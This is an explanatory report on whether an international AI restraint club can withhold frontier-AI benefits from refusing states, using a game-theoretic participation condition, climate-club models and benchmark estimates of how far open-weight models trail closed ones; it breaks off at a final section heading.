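# Can the Benefits of Frontier AI Be Withheld from States That Refuse to Join a Restraint Club?

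## What a restraint club offers and what excludability means

A restraint club is a group of states that limit dangerous AI development, help enforce the limits, and reserve certain benefits for members. No states have founded one, but researchers have outlined several since 2024, and in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies proposed a related idea to the G7. In most versions, states that accept the limits and help enforce them get access to advanced AI, and other states do not.

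Suppose the club invites a middle-income state that has a few data centres, some promising start-ups and no company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. If it joins, it must open its data centres to inspectors, drop any plan to train its own frontier model, and help pay for monitoring other countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, expects small countries to be reluctant to pay for monitoring because the cost is large relative to their economies. In return, the club offers a lower risk of global catastrophe, but the state gets that benefit whether or not it joins.

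### Why lower risk is no reason to join

Economists would class the lower risk as a public good, something that reaches everyone once it exists. A river embankment, for example, protects every house behind it, including one whose owner refused to pay. That owner is a free rider, a party that enjoys a shared benefit without paying its share of the cost. A swimming pool is a club good, because many people can use it at once but a gate can keep outsiders out. The gate makes the pool excludable, meaning that the owner can withhold it from those who do not contribute, at a cost the owner is willing to bear. The definition includes cost because almost anything can be fenced off. A town could enclose ten kilometres of beach and sell tickets, but if the fence and guards cost more than the tickets bring in, the town will leave the beach open.

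Preventing an AI catastrophe is like building the embankment. If MIRI's researchers are right that one uncontrolled superintelligence, built anywhere, would endanger everyone, then stopping it protects everyone, and each state can reason that the club will succeed without its help. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes a collective action problem of this kind. All states may gain from common safety standards, yet any one state may have a reason to ignore them, particularly if it fears for its own AI industry.

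A restraint club is more vulnerable to holdouts than a village building an embankment. The village can finish without the last householder's money, but a single reckless project outside the club could undo everyone else's caution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would likely last a couple of years before the next competitor did. These are rough figures from 2025, and the team concedes that nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence. Even a non-member that isn't trying to build superintelligence creates problems for the club. Members must monitor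 it, its firms can undercut theirs because they bear no compliance costs, and restless researchers can move there.

So the club badly wants the state to join, but the state has little reason to do so. Dennis and colleagues suggest giving it a reason by making access to AI's benefits conditional on taking part. Game theorists would write the state's choice as a participation condition, an inequality that holds when a state gains more from joining the club than from staying out. The club can make joining the better choice only by offering things it can withhold from non-members.

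### What the club could withhold

The proposals include six main kinds of benefit, which differ a good deal in what happens if a member takes the benefit and then leaves the club.

| Benefit | What a member would receive | If the member later quits |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models over the internet | Answers from a frontier model that stays on the provider's servers | The provider switches access off |
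| Model weights | A model's trained parameters, to run on the member's own machines | The member keeps its copy |
| Chips and cloud computing | Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, as hardware or by the hour | Rented compute stops at once; purchased chips stay, wear out and go out of date |
| Know-how | Training methods, data sets, skilled engineers | The member keeps what its people have learned |
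| AI-made goods | New medicines, diagnostic tools, cleaner energy technology | Deliveries stop; earlier ones remain |
| Security help | Cyber defence, protection against biological weapons, shared intelligence | Support stops; the member keeps any tools it already holds |

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) worries about the benefits in the right-hand column, warning that badly designed sharing could let a state defect and keep the compute and model weights. This gives the club a reason to offer benefits that stay on its own machines. But a benefit that the club can switch off leaves the member dependent on the club, so the member would rather have the weights. Dennis and colleagues note that a state that had planned around such access would be worse off than before if the provider reneged.

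*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use AI benefits as a bargaining tool, lists ways to provide part of a benefit rather than all or none of it. A provider could offer models one to three generations old, or narrow models for a field such as healthcare. It could offer a stronger model but monitor its use, filter its answers or slow it down. It could also supply compute that runs existing models but cannot train new ones.

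Only some of these benefits are club goods in the strict sense. Another state can copy a model's weights with almost no loss to the others. A chip sold to one buyer is unavailable to others, so a club gives up some of its supply each time it rewards a member with chips. Access to a model over the internet falls somewhere in between, since every answer uses a little compute.

Money is easier to withhold than the other benefits, because the club need only decline to pay. O'Keefe includes cash in his list, and Dennis and colleagues devote one of their three approaches to sharing financial proceeds, through transfers, equity in AI companies or a global fund. But the sender loses the full amount it shares, and Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a shorter summary of that report with the same title, expect companies to resist giving up profits. Extending access to an existing model costs much less, which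 is a large part of its appeal as a reward and the reason it matters so much whether outsiders can get access anyway.

### Who proposes the bargain

O'Keefe modelled his club on Atoms for Peace, the American nuclear-sharing programme of the 1950s. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and coordinate to keep high-risk systems from non-members. The benefits might include subsidised access to deployed frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity to run them, and cash. Non-members would face export controls on chips, which O'Keefe would extend to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to both frontier hardware and software.

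Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes withholding only chips as the penalty. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that a new International AI Agency had found compliant with its safeguards. He expects the threat to hold because new generations of chips arrive too fast for anyone to stockpile them for long, and because states with strict rules would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut them. He acknowledges that his argument assumes better AI will keep requiring much more compute. He would find the scheme much less persuasive if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to train across scattered machines.

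The MIRI team's draft treaty is far stricter. Members would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation) and would approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Existing models would stay in use. Only members could own or operate the chips and chip factories that need international supervision, and members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications. Non-members would get no chips, and their AI services would face import bans.

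Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries, while a companion post by MIRI argues that the treaty can work without worldwide membership. These positions are compatible only because the team separates joining from complying. A state that never signs would still lack chips, and if it raced for superintelligence anyway, it would face sanctions, then cyber operations, then the seizure or disabling of its hardware. The MIRI plan therefore relies on force for much of what O'Keefe hopes to achieve with rewards. The post concedes that non-members' progress on algorithms could, in an extreme case, cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but claims without a supporting calculation that this would take a state with few chips many years.

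The schemes also differ in what members gain over time. Under O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans, companies keep building better models, subject to safety rules, so members' access or chips improve each year and an excluded state keeps missing the newest generation. How much that state loses depends on the lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it appears in a model non-members can use. Under the MIRI plan, frontier development stops. Members have supervised use of existing models, some of which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. By Scher and colleagues' figures, two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the treaty's ceiling on training compute. A non-member could keep running models that the treaty would forbid members to train from scratch, although Scher and colleagues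 expect that states without many chips could not run high-end models at a competitive cost.

The more a club restrains AI, the less new AI it can offer as a reward. A club that freezes the frontier has to rely mainly on chips, supervised compute and penalties.

The proposals also differ on China. MIRI's coalition starts with the United States and China as joint leaders, Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely, and O'Keefe leaves the question open. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly urged cooperation on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips that would exclude China. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports this secondhand, citing a source who spoke to CNBC. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)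 reports that the leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models to improve cyber defence. Neither account mentions a limit on members' own AI development, so the arrangements discussed at the G7 seem closer to an access club than to a restraint club.

In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing and for a UN-linked institution to set standards. Their statement, as described in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), includes no benefit that a refusing state would lose, and the United States and China did not sign it. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which LaForge and Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on safety rules. These countries could do so without owning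 the frontier models because they control who sells to their citizens.

### Ways round the gate

An invited state that refuses to join may find other ways to get much of what the club withholds. Economists and game theorists call the share it gets this way "leakage". Here leakage runs from 0, when a non-member gets none of the club's benefits, to 1, when it gets all of them.

Non-members could still gain some of the benefits through four routes that are lawful or hard to police. The most obvious is open-weight models, since a developer that publishes its weights can no longer control who runs them. The second is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It can turn access to a model into something like a copy, so a member state, or a company inside one, might pass the benefit to non-members without ever holding the weights. The third is algorithmic progress,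 which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. As better methods spread through papers, code and people who change jobs, they make a chip embargo less effective. The fourth is trade, since a state that cannot use a model may still be able to buy a drug that the model helped to design. Smuggled chips and stolen weights are further routes, but there the club at least has a rule to enforce.

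The bargain can still work when one benefit leaks heavily, but low leakage does not guarantee that it will. For each benefit, the club and the invited state need to know whether the club can withhold it, whether the club will, and whether the loss would matter to the state.

Whether a benefit can be withheld is mostly a technical matter, and the answer varies by benefit. AI companies already refuse service to whole countries. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including China, Russia and Iran, and Anthropic did not offer its Claude models in nine. Users in those countries may still get access through a foreign intermediary. Companies cannot withhold open-weight models by refusing service.

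Whether the club would withhold access depends on its own interests. The same models were on sale in most other countries, so an AI club would have to take a service away from paying customers, many of them in friendly states. Clare and colleagues expect commercial pressure to favour adding users and entering new markets instead. Security help is especially awkward to refuse, because a cyberattack or epidemic that starts in an undefended country can spread to club members. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with China for a similar reason, since a collision in orbit is bad for both. Refusing access too readily may also make prospective members wonder whether their own access is safe. PYMNTS reported that a US order cutting off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, issued days before the G7 met, had increased European and Canadian worries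 about an American "kill switch".

Whether the loss matters depends on the state. Dennis and colleagues observe that countries with few computers and poor internet access may gain less from AI, so the threat of exclusion is weakest against some of the states that most need help. Our middle-income state, with data centres and start-ups, has more to lose. A state with its own advanced AI programme would also give something up by joining. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it, and argues that benefits alone are unlikely to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China might fear that the United States would accept the concession, keep control of the technology and later break its word. To get such a state to join, the club might have to offer it a say over the most advanced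 models, which their present owners have shown little sign of wanting to share.

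## Game models of clubs that trade benefits for restraint

Comparing the invited state's payoffs as a member and as an outsider shows how much of the club's benefits can leak to outsiders before the state does better by refusing to join.

### The participation condition

Suppose the state values everything in a single unit, such as billions of dollars a year. Five quantities bear on its decision:

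- b, the reduction in risk that the state gains from its own joining;
- V, the value to the state of the benefits that the club reserves for members;
- λ, the leakage, here as a share of V;
- P, any penalty that the club imposes for staying out, such as a tariff;
- c, the cost of restraint and enforcement.

The other members also reduce the risk by some amount B, and the state gets that reduction whatever it decides. As a member it therefore has B + b + V − c. As a non-member it has B + λV − P. It joins if the member's total is at least as large:

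B + b + V − c ≥ B + λV − P

B appears on both sides, so it cancels, and rearranging the rest gives the participation condition:

b + (1 − λ)V + P ≥ c

The term (1 − λ)V is the part of the club's benefits that the state can get only by joining. To find the highest leakage the club can tolerate, subtract b and P from both sides, divide by V and solve for λ. The state joins as long as λ is no higher than

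λ\* = 1 − (c − b − P)/V

In an invented example, the benefits are worth V = 100, restraint costs c = 30, joining adds b = 2 in safety, and the club imposes no penalty (P = 0). Then λ\* = 1 − 28/100 = 0.72. If the state could get 80% of the benefits outside the club, joining would bring only 20 in extra benefits and 2 in safety at a cost of 30, so it would refuse.

The threshold λ\* depends heavily on V and c. If V were 200, the club could tolerate leakage of 0.86. If instead c were 80, as it might be for a state that had hoped to build its own frontier models, λ\* would fall to 0.22. If c is no larger than b + P, the state joins even if every benefit leaks. If c is larger than b + P + V, it stays out even if no benefits leak.

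V usually combines several benefits, so λ is the average of their leakage rates, weighted by value. Suppose that access to models makes up 60 of the 100 and chips make up 40. If all of the models' value leaks but only a fifth of the chips' value does, overall leakage is (60 + 8)/100 = 0.68, and the state in the example still joins because access to the chips is enough to persuade it.

The condition has to hold again whenever a member considers leaving. Model weights that the member would keep after quitting count as fully leaked until newer models make them obsolete, so they may give a state a reason to join but not to stay.

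The value of b is usually small. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models the equivalent for carbon emissions. The simplest version of the model assumes that countries differ only in size. Each country, acting alone, then sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide harm from a ton of carbon dioxide multiplied by its share of world output. By the same reasoning, a state with 2% of the world economy would count about 2% of the worldwide benefit of its restraint. However, b could be very large for a state that could plausibly build a dangerous system itself, because refusing would endanger its own population along with everyone else's, but only if its leaders believe the danger is real.

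### From lag to leakage

Many of the club's benefits reach outsiders late rather than never, so the club needs a way to turn a delay into a share of value. Suppose the value of frontier AI to a state grows by a constant factor g each year. After t years it is worth V₀g<sup>t</sup>, where V₀ is its value at the start. A non-member whose models are L years behind gets what the frontier offered L years earlier, which is V₀g<sup>t−L</sup>. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the leakage:

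λ = g<sup>−L</sup>

With a lag of four months, L is one third. If the value of AI doubles every year, λ = 2<sup>−1/3</sup> ≈ 0.79, which is above the invented example's threshold of 0.72, so the state stays out and the club fails. If the value grows tenfold every year, λ = 10<sup>−1/3</sup> ≈ 0.46 and the club holds. An outsider loses far more from the same lag when AI is improving quickly.

| Yearly growth in AI's value | 2-month lag | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
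|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 2 times | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

A modest penalty can make up for a short lag. With P = 10, the threshold in the example rises to 1 − 18/100 = 0.82, so the state joins when AI's value doubles yearly and the lag is four months. Without the penalty, the club would need a lag of nearly six months.

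The formula assumes that an older model is worth what the frontier was worth when that model was new. This may overstate the value of old models for cyber defence, where a bank with last year's tools may face attackers with this year's. It may understate their value for translating documents, since a model that already does the job well loses little when a better one appears. The formula also assumes that outsiders can run as much AI as they want. If a non-member has chips for only half the use it would like, and value rises in proportion to use, leakage in the doubling case falls from 0.79 to about 0.40. Chip controls can therefore support a club even when the models are free to download.

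Researchers can estimate the lag by comparing models' scores on the same tests. The growth factor, g, is much harder to estimate because it refers to what AI is worth to a particular state. A model that scores twice as well may add a great deal to one country's income and almost nothing to another's.

### When the club halts its own frontier

So far the frontier has kept moving. If the club stops it, outsiders begin to catch up. If they are four months behind at the halt and keep improving at the old pace, leakage starts at 0.46 in the favourable case of tenfold yearly growth. It reaches 0.68 after two months and passes the threshold of 0.72 about nine days later. After four months, outsiders have everything the club has, and λ is 1.

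At that point (1 − λ)V is zero and the participation condition becomes b + P ≥ c. In the example, the club would need a penalty of at least 28 to keep the state in. An outsider that depends on copying members' models would stall once it caught up. One with its own researchers and enough chips would go past the frozen frontier, so joining would mean giving up the better models it could have built, which raises c.

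Slowing the frontier causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the club's rules reduce the growth in AI's value to 30% a year, and outsiders still follow four months behind. Leakage then rises to about 0.92, from 0.79 when value doubled yearly, because the same delay now deprives outsiders of a smaller share of the value.

A club that halts its own frontier AI development therefore has to hold outsiders back as well, as MIRI's draft treaty tries to do. Such a club can still offer chips, which may be enough to keep the state in, as in the package above. But chip-making outside the club can catch up too, and the offer would be less attractive to a state that already has enough chips.

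### The temptation to sell to outsiders

The condition treats λ as fixed by technology, but λ also depends on what members choose to do. One of Nordhaus's requirements for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at relatively low cost to themselves. Suppliers that withhold AI from a holdout lose sales, while the benefit goes to all members.

Withholding benefits from holdouts creates a second free-rider problem, because members must contribute to the exclusion as well as to the restraint, and each would rather leave the exclusion to the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten members have agreed not to supply a holdout. A member that breaks the agreement earns 5 from the sale. The holdout then has less reason to join, so the club loses 20, or 2 per member. The seller still comes out 3 ahead, so it sells. Every other member can make the same calculation,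 and if enough of them sell, the holdout gets nearly everything.

If only two members could supply the benefit and they shared the whole loss, each would earn 5 by selling but lose 10, so neither would sell. Concentrated supply makes withholding easier to sustain, but the companies that would make the sale bear hardly any of the club's loss, so their governments would have to forbid it. Several members may also sell indirectly, through a cloud provider or a reseller in a third country, and each can then blame another for the leak. The club could punish members that sell, but punishment also hurts the members that impose it, so they may again leave it to others.

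### Tying emission cuts to shared research

Environmental economists have studied this kind of bargain since the 1990s, because a stable climate is also a public good. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), reviewing that work in *International Environmental Agreements*, call a coalition profitable if every member does better than it would if nobody cooperated, and stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A treaty can be profitable but unstable, since a country may prefer the treaty to no treaty but like it best when every other country signs and it stays out.

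Without some added inducement, stable coalitions are small. In Nordhaus's model with identical countries, they have two or three members no matter how many countries there are. As a coalition grows, its members take more of each other's losses into account and cut emissions more deeply, so each would save more by leaving. Ten identical countries end up in five pairs, with an average carbon price one fifth of the efficient level.

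Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, proposed linking an emissions treaty to a research agreement whose benefits members could keep to themselves. A country that abandoned its emissions cuts would lose access to the shared research. In their model, the research agreement is stable on its own, and linking the two also stabilises the emissions treaty. The result depends heavily on how much outsiders benefit from the research. Rubio (2015) points out in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change* that the 1997 version of the model sets spillovers to non-signatories at zero, which means that λ in the participation condition is zero for the research. In that version's numerical example, every country joins.

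The result changes once research leaks. *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change* (El-Sayed and Rubio, 2013) models a country's useful knowledge as its own research plus some fraction of everyone else's. The fraction is 1 among members, who share fully with each other, and between 0 and 1 for outsiders. Countries first decide whether to join. Members then choose their research spending together while outsiders choose theirs alone, and finally each country sets its own emissions.

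In this model, at most six countries join, even when hundreds are affected and spillovers to outsiders are very small. This is less encouraging than one would expect from the participation condition. As spillovers grow, membership falls to three. Members invest more in research than outsiders do and end up with higher total costs, while their cooperation lowers outsiders' costs. The excludable benefit and the burden grow together because members who pool their research also agree to pay for more of it.

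El-Sayed and Rubio then modeled a lighter agreement, in which members share results but each decides its own spending. Every country joins, whatever the spillover, but the agreement achieves only a small part of the possible gains. An AI club that offered access and asked for little restraint would probably also attract many states but do little to reduce the risk.

Rubio's later model gives a more hopeful result. In it, enough research can produce a breakthrough technology that ends a country's emissions. An agreement that includes every country is then stable if the damage from each unit of emissions is large enough and spillovers aren't very great. A country that left would lose the shared results and have to spend more on its own research than it had spent as a member, so it has a financial reason to stay, separate from any climate benefit.

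The closest published parallel to λ\* is in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2003). In their model, excludability ranges from 0, where outsiders get the research benefits as fully as members do, to 1, where outsiders get none. Every country signs the research agreement if excludability is above some threshold, and only some sign if it is below. They write that the excludability of research depends on whether inventors can patent their work and how long the patents last.

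Carraro and Marchiori also ask whether states would agree to link the two subjects in the first place, a question omitted from the earlier models. In their model, states first vote on the linkage, and the vote must be unanimous. Linkage may bring more countries into the emissions treaty but drive others out of the research agreement, because some of them wanted the research without the emissions cuts. The AI equivalent would be a government that would sign a deal on access to models but not one that also limited its own laboratories.

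Members may even prefer a smaller club. In their 1997 review, Carraro and Siniscalco describe an example in which shared research gives members a competitive edge over outsiders. The edge shrinks as more countries join, so members may do best by turning away some applicants. If states value advanced AI mainly for an economic or military lead over rivals, V would also fall as the club grew, and members might not want to admit the last few states.

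*Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) treats research as a full public good, so nothing can be withheld from outsiders and λ is 1. Outsiders always do better than members. In some cases, the stable coalition is just large enough to be worth forming and achieves very little. In others, a large and useful coalition is stable because if one member leaves, the rest do better by dissolving it and acting separately, which leaves the departing country worse off. Each member stays because the club would not survive without it, and b is then large for every member.

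### The threat to exclude the United States

In March 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission targets for industrialised countries. Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002), in *Back to Kyoto?*, asked whether the European Union, Japan and Russia could bring it back by offering to share research with it only if it rejoined. They simulated six regions (the United States, the European Union, Japan, Russia, China and the rest of the world). Each region chose its investment and research spending, and those not bound by Kyoto also chose their emission cuts. Part of each year's new knowledge reached every country, and a further part reached only countries inside the research agreement. They varied the size of the members-only part because they were unsure how much knowledge the club could keep to itself.

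The offer had to leave all four participants better off than under the situation in 2002. The United States had to lose by leaving the joint deal, and none of the others could gain by dropping out of the research. The threat also had to be credible. Buchner and colleagues defined it as credible if the others would rather shut the United States out of the research than let it in while it goes on refusing to cut emissions. If they would rather let it in, the United States can ignore the threat.

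The United States preferred sharing research without cutting emissions to doing both, at every size of the members-only part that Buchner and colleagues tried. The joint deal beat the existing situation for all four only when the members-only part was fairly large, at 0.66 or more on a tested range of 0.10 to 1.50, and the United States was the hardest to satisfy. Buchner and colleagues had chosen conditions that favoured the plan, ruling out international trade in emission permits because it makes cuts cheaper and so makes new research less valuable. Even so, they concluded that their results did not seem to support the linkage as an effective way to get the United States to ratify.

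Almost the same credibility test applies to AI. A threat to exclude a holdout is credible only if the club is better off excluding it than selling to it while it continues to refuse the limits. If the holdout is a large market or a source of good researchers, members lose a lot by excluding it, and the holdout knows this. A club can more easily threaten states whose trade it won't miss, but a club trying to prevent catastrophe mostly needs the large states to join.

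### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus added a penalty instead of a reward. In his club, each member guarantees a minimum domestic carbon price, which is a charge for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted. Members put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, however much carbon went into making them. Members make no payments to each other, and outsiders do not retaliate. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with 11 tariff rates, from 0% to 10%. For each combination, he searched for a coalition that no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

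His example of the United States fits the participation condition. Suppose that all other high-income countries have joined, the carbon price is $25 and the tariff is 4%. If the United States joins, it spends an extra $11.6 billion a year on cutting emissions and avoids an extra $3.4 billion of climate damage to itself. With no tariff, it loses $8.2 billion a year by joining, so it stays out. With the tariff, it gains $36.7 billion a year as a member, mainly from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, and loses $15.6 billion a year as a non-member from the tariffs on its own exports. So b is 3.4, (1 − λ)V is 36.7, P is 15.6 and c is 11.6, and joining leaves the United States $44.1 billion a year better off. The penalty would have been enough to make joining worthwhile even without the gains from taxing others.

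In Nordhaus's simulations, no region joined the club at any carbon price when the tariff was zero. When he started from the original Kyoto members and gave them no way to penalise outsiders, the coalition collapsed every time. With tariffs, the results depended on how much the club asked of its members.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Result of the penalty tariff |
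|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All potential gains at 3% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All potential gains at 3% or more |
| $50 | 36% | Nearly all potential gains at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Few gains except at the highest rates; some regions stay out even at 10% |

The $100 club fails because the cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price, while the penalty for staying out does not. At moderate tariffs, a $100 target produces a lower world average carbon price than a $50 target, because so few regions join the stricter club and those few can do little harm to outsiders. Regions with carbon-intensive economies are the least likely to join. Across the 40 combinations of target price and nonzero tariff, Canada joined in 88% and South Africa in 45%.

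An AI club faces a sharper trade-off between strictness and membership than a climate club does. A climate club's tariff keeps its force when the club becomes stricter, but an AI club's rewards shrink, so V falls as c rises. This counts against MIRI's freeze unless its penalties are far heavier than any Nordhaus considered, which MIRI intends them to be.

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, a later test of Nordhaus's proposal, supports the general idea. In its analysis, a climate club achieves between 33% and 68% of the carbon reduction that an ideal worldwide carbon price would bring, depending on whether the European Union starts it alone, with the United States, or with the United States and China. Carbon border taxes, which charge imports for the carbon emitted in making them, achieve 3.4%. They achieve less because they serve a different purpose and do little to make exporting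 countries join a club.

Nordhaus left out payments between members because he thought arguments over shares would break up the club. If three members split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new split can be overturned in the same way. Dutta and Mateen (2025) model his proposal formally and find that payments can enlarge the club. Without payments, it has at most three members. If members can voluntarily pay non-members, it grows to half of all countries, and if non-members can make payments too, there is an outcome in which every country takes part. An AI club that shared cash or computing time would have to work out whether payments were more likely to enlarge it or break it up, since its members would be bargaining over the kind of divisible gain that worried Nordhaus.

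### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A small tariff benefits the country that levies it if nobody retaliates. In Nordhaus's model, an extra 1% tariff on Chinese goods raises American national income by 0.1%. Because members of his club gain from the tariff, they have no reason to drop it. He contrasts this with most sanctions, which hurt the sender as well as the target. Refusing to sell AI is like most sanctions, since it also hurts the seller. The closest AI counterpart to his tariff is MIRI's proposed ban on importing AI services from non-members, though a ban raises no revenue and leaves members' customers with less choice.

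In the research-sharing models, the reward also makes restraint easier, because better clean technology lowers the cost of cutting emissions. Nordhaus (2021) relies on this too in *Dynamic climate clubs*, which extends his club model over many years, and concludes that tariffs combined with rapid progress in low-carbon technology can meet governments' goals. Progress in AI has the opposite effect. As models improve, a state gives up more by restraining itself, and algorithmic advances let it defy the limits with fewer chips. The reward may even help a state break the limits, because a strong coding model is useful for building the next model.

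Carbon does its harm gradually, and each ton matters about as much as the last. Nordhaus did not model a catastrophic threshold, which he suspected would change the problem. If damage became unlimited beyond some level of emissions, he wrote, many different combinations of countries could keep the world below it. Such an arrangement might survive one country leaving but not several countries entering and leaving. MIRI sees superintelligence as a threshold of this kind, except that a single project can cross it. A coalition covering 90% of the world's AI chips might therefore not be enough, though one covering 90% of emissions would be a great success in a climate model.

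The timing also differs between climate and AI clubs. Nordhaus's 2015 model has one period, centred on 2011, and each region chooses once. A state invited into an AI club can wait, and waiting has value if the state expects to get the club's current models cheaply within a year. It can also join, take what it can keep, and then leave. A member of a climate club can't do this, because it can't take its access to another country's market with it.

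The treaty models also assume that leakage comes from the members. In Carraro and Marchiori's account, outsiders get whatever spills over from the cooperating countries, so tighter control by the members means less leakage. But a developer in a non-member state can train a strong model and publish its weights. Even if the members kept every promise they made to each other, λ would then depend on how far that developer trailed the frontier.

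## Benchmark and market data on open-weight models

Several Chinese companies already publish strong open-weight models. Estimates of how far these models trail the frontier range from about one month to nearly a year, depending on the tests used and how researchers measure the gap.

### How researchers measure the lag

A closed model is one that people can use only through servers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model to score at least as high on the same tests.

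States that refuse to join can also start from an open-weight model. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the first closed model to match that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

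One measure of how far open models lag is how long ago the best closed models were only as good as today's best open ones. A government deciding whether to join would care more about how long it must wait for an open model as good as today's best closed one. These two periods are the same length when progress is steady, but the wait is longer if closed models have just jumped ahead.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then averaged the results. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and treated the open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.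 This rule is generous because a model that is probably weaker can still count as having caught up. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI more than eight months.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight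 because it has only a few such simulations.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the nearest match is GPT-5.2, from six months earlier.

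Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, includes two newer estimates, one for hacking and one for following furniture assembly from photographs.

| Source | Abilities compared | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best available | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | Best available | 4, or 6 if the open model must score higher |
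| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning, September 2026 | Best available | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

These differences are large enough to decide whether a club works. If the value of AI doubles every year, Epoch's first estimate of a three-month lag means leakage of 0.84, and the state in the earlier invented example would stay out. With CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, leakage is 0.63 and the state would join.

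Researchers also disagree about whether open models are catching up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three periods, each with its own benchmarks, and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each period. In the second period, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. In the current one, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period.

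Three periods are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on the starting model. GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2, which began the same period and scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, after six months. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. Epoch's average lengthened slightly over roughly the same years, while AISI's shortened.

### Why the figures may be wrong in either direction

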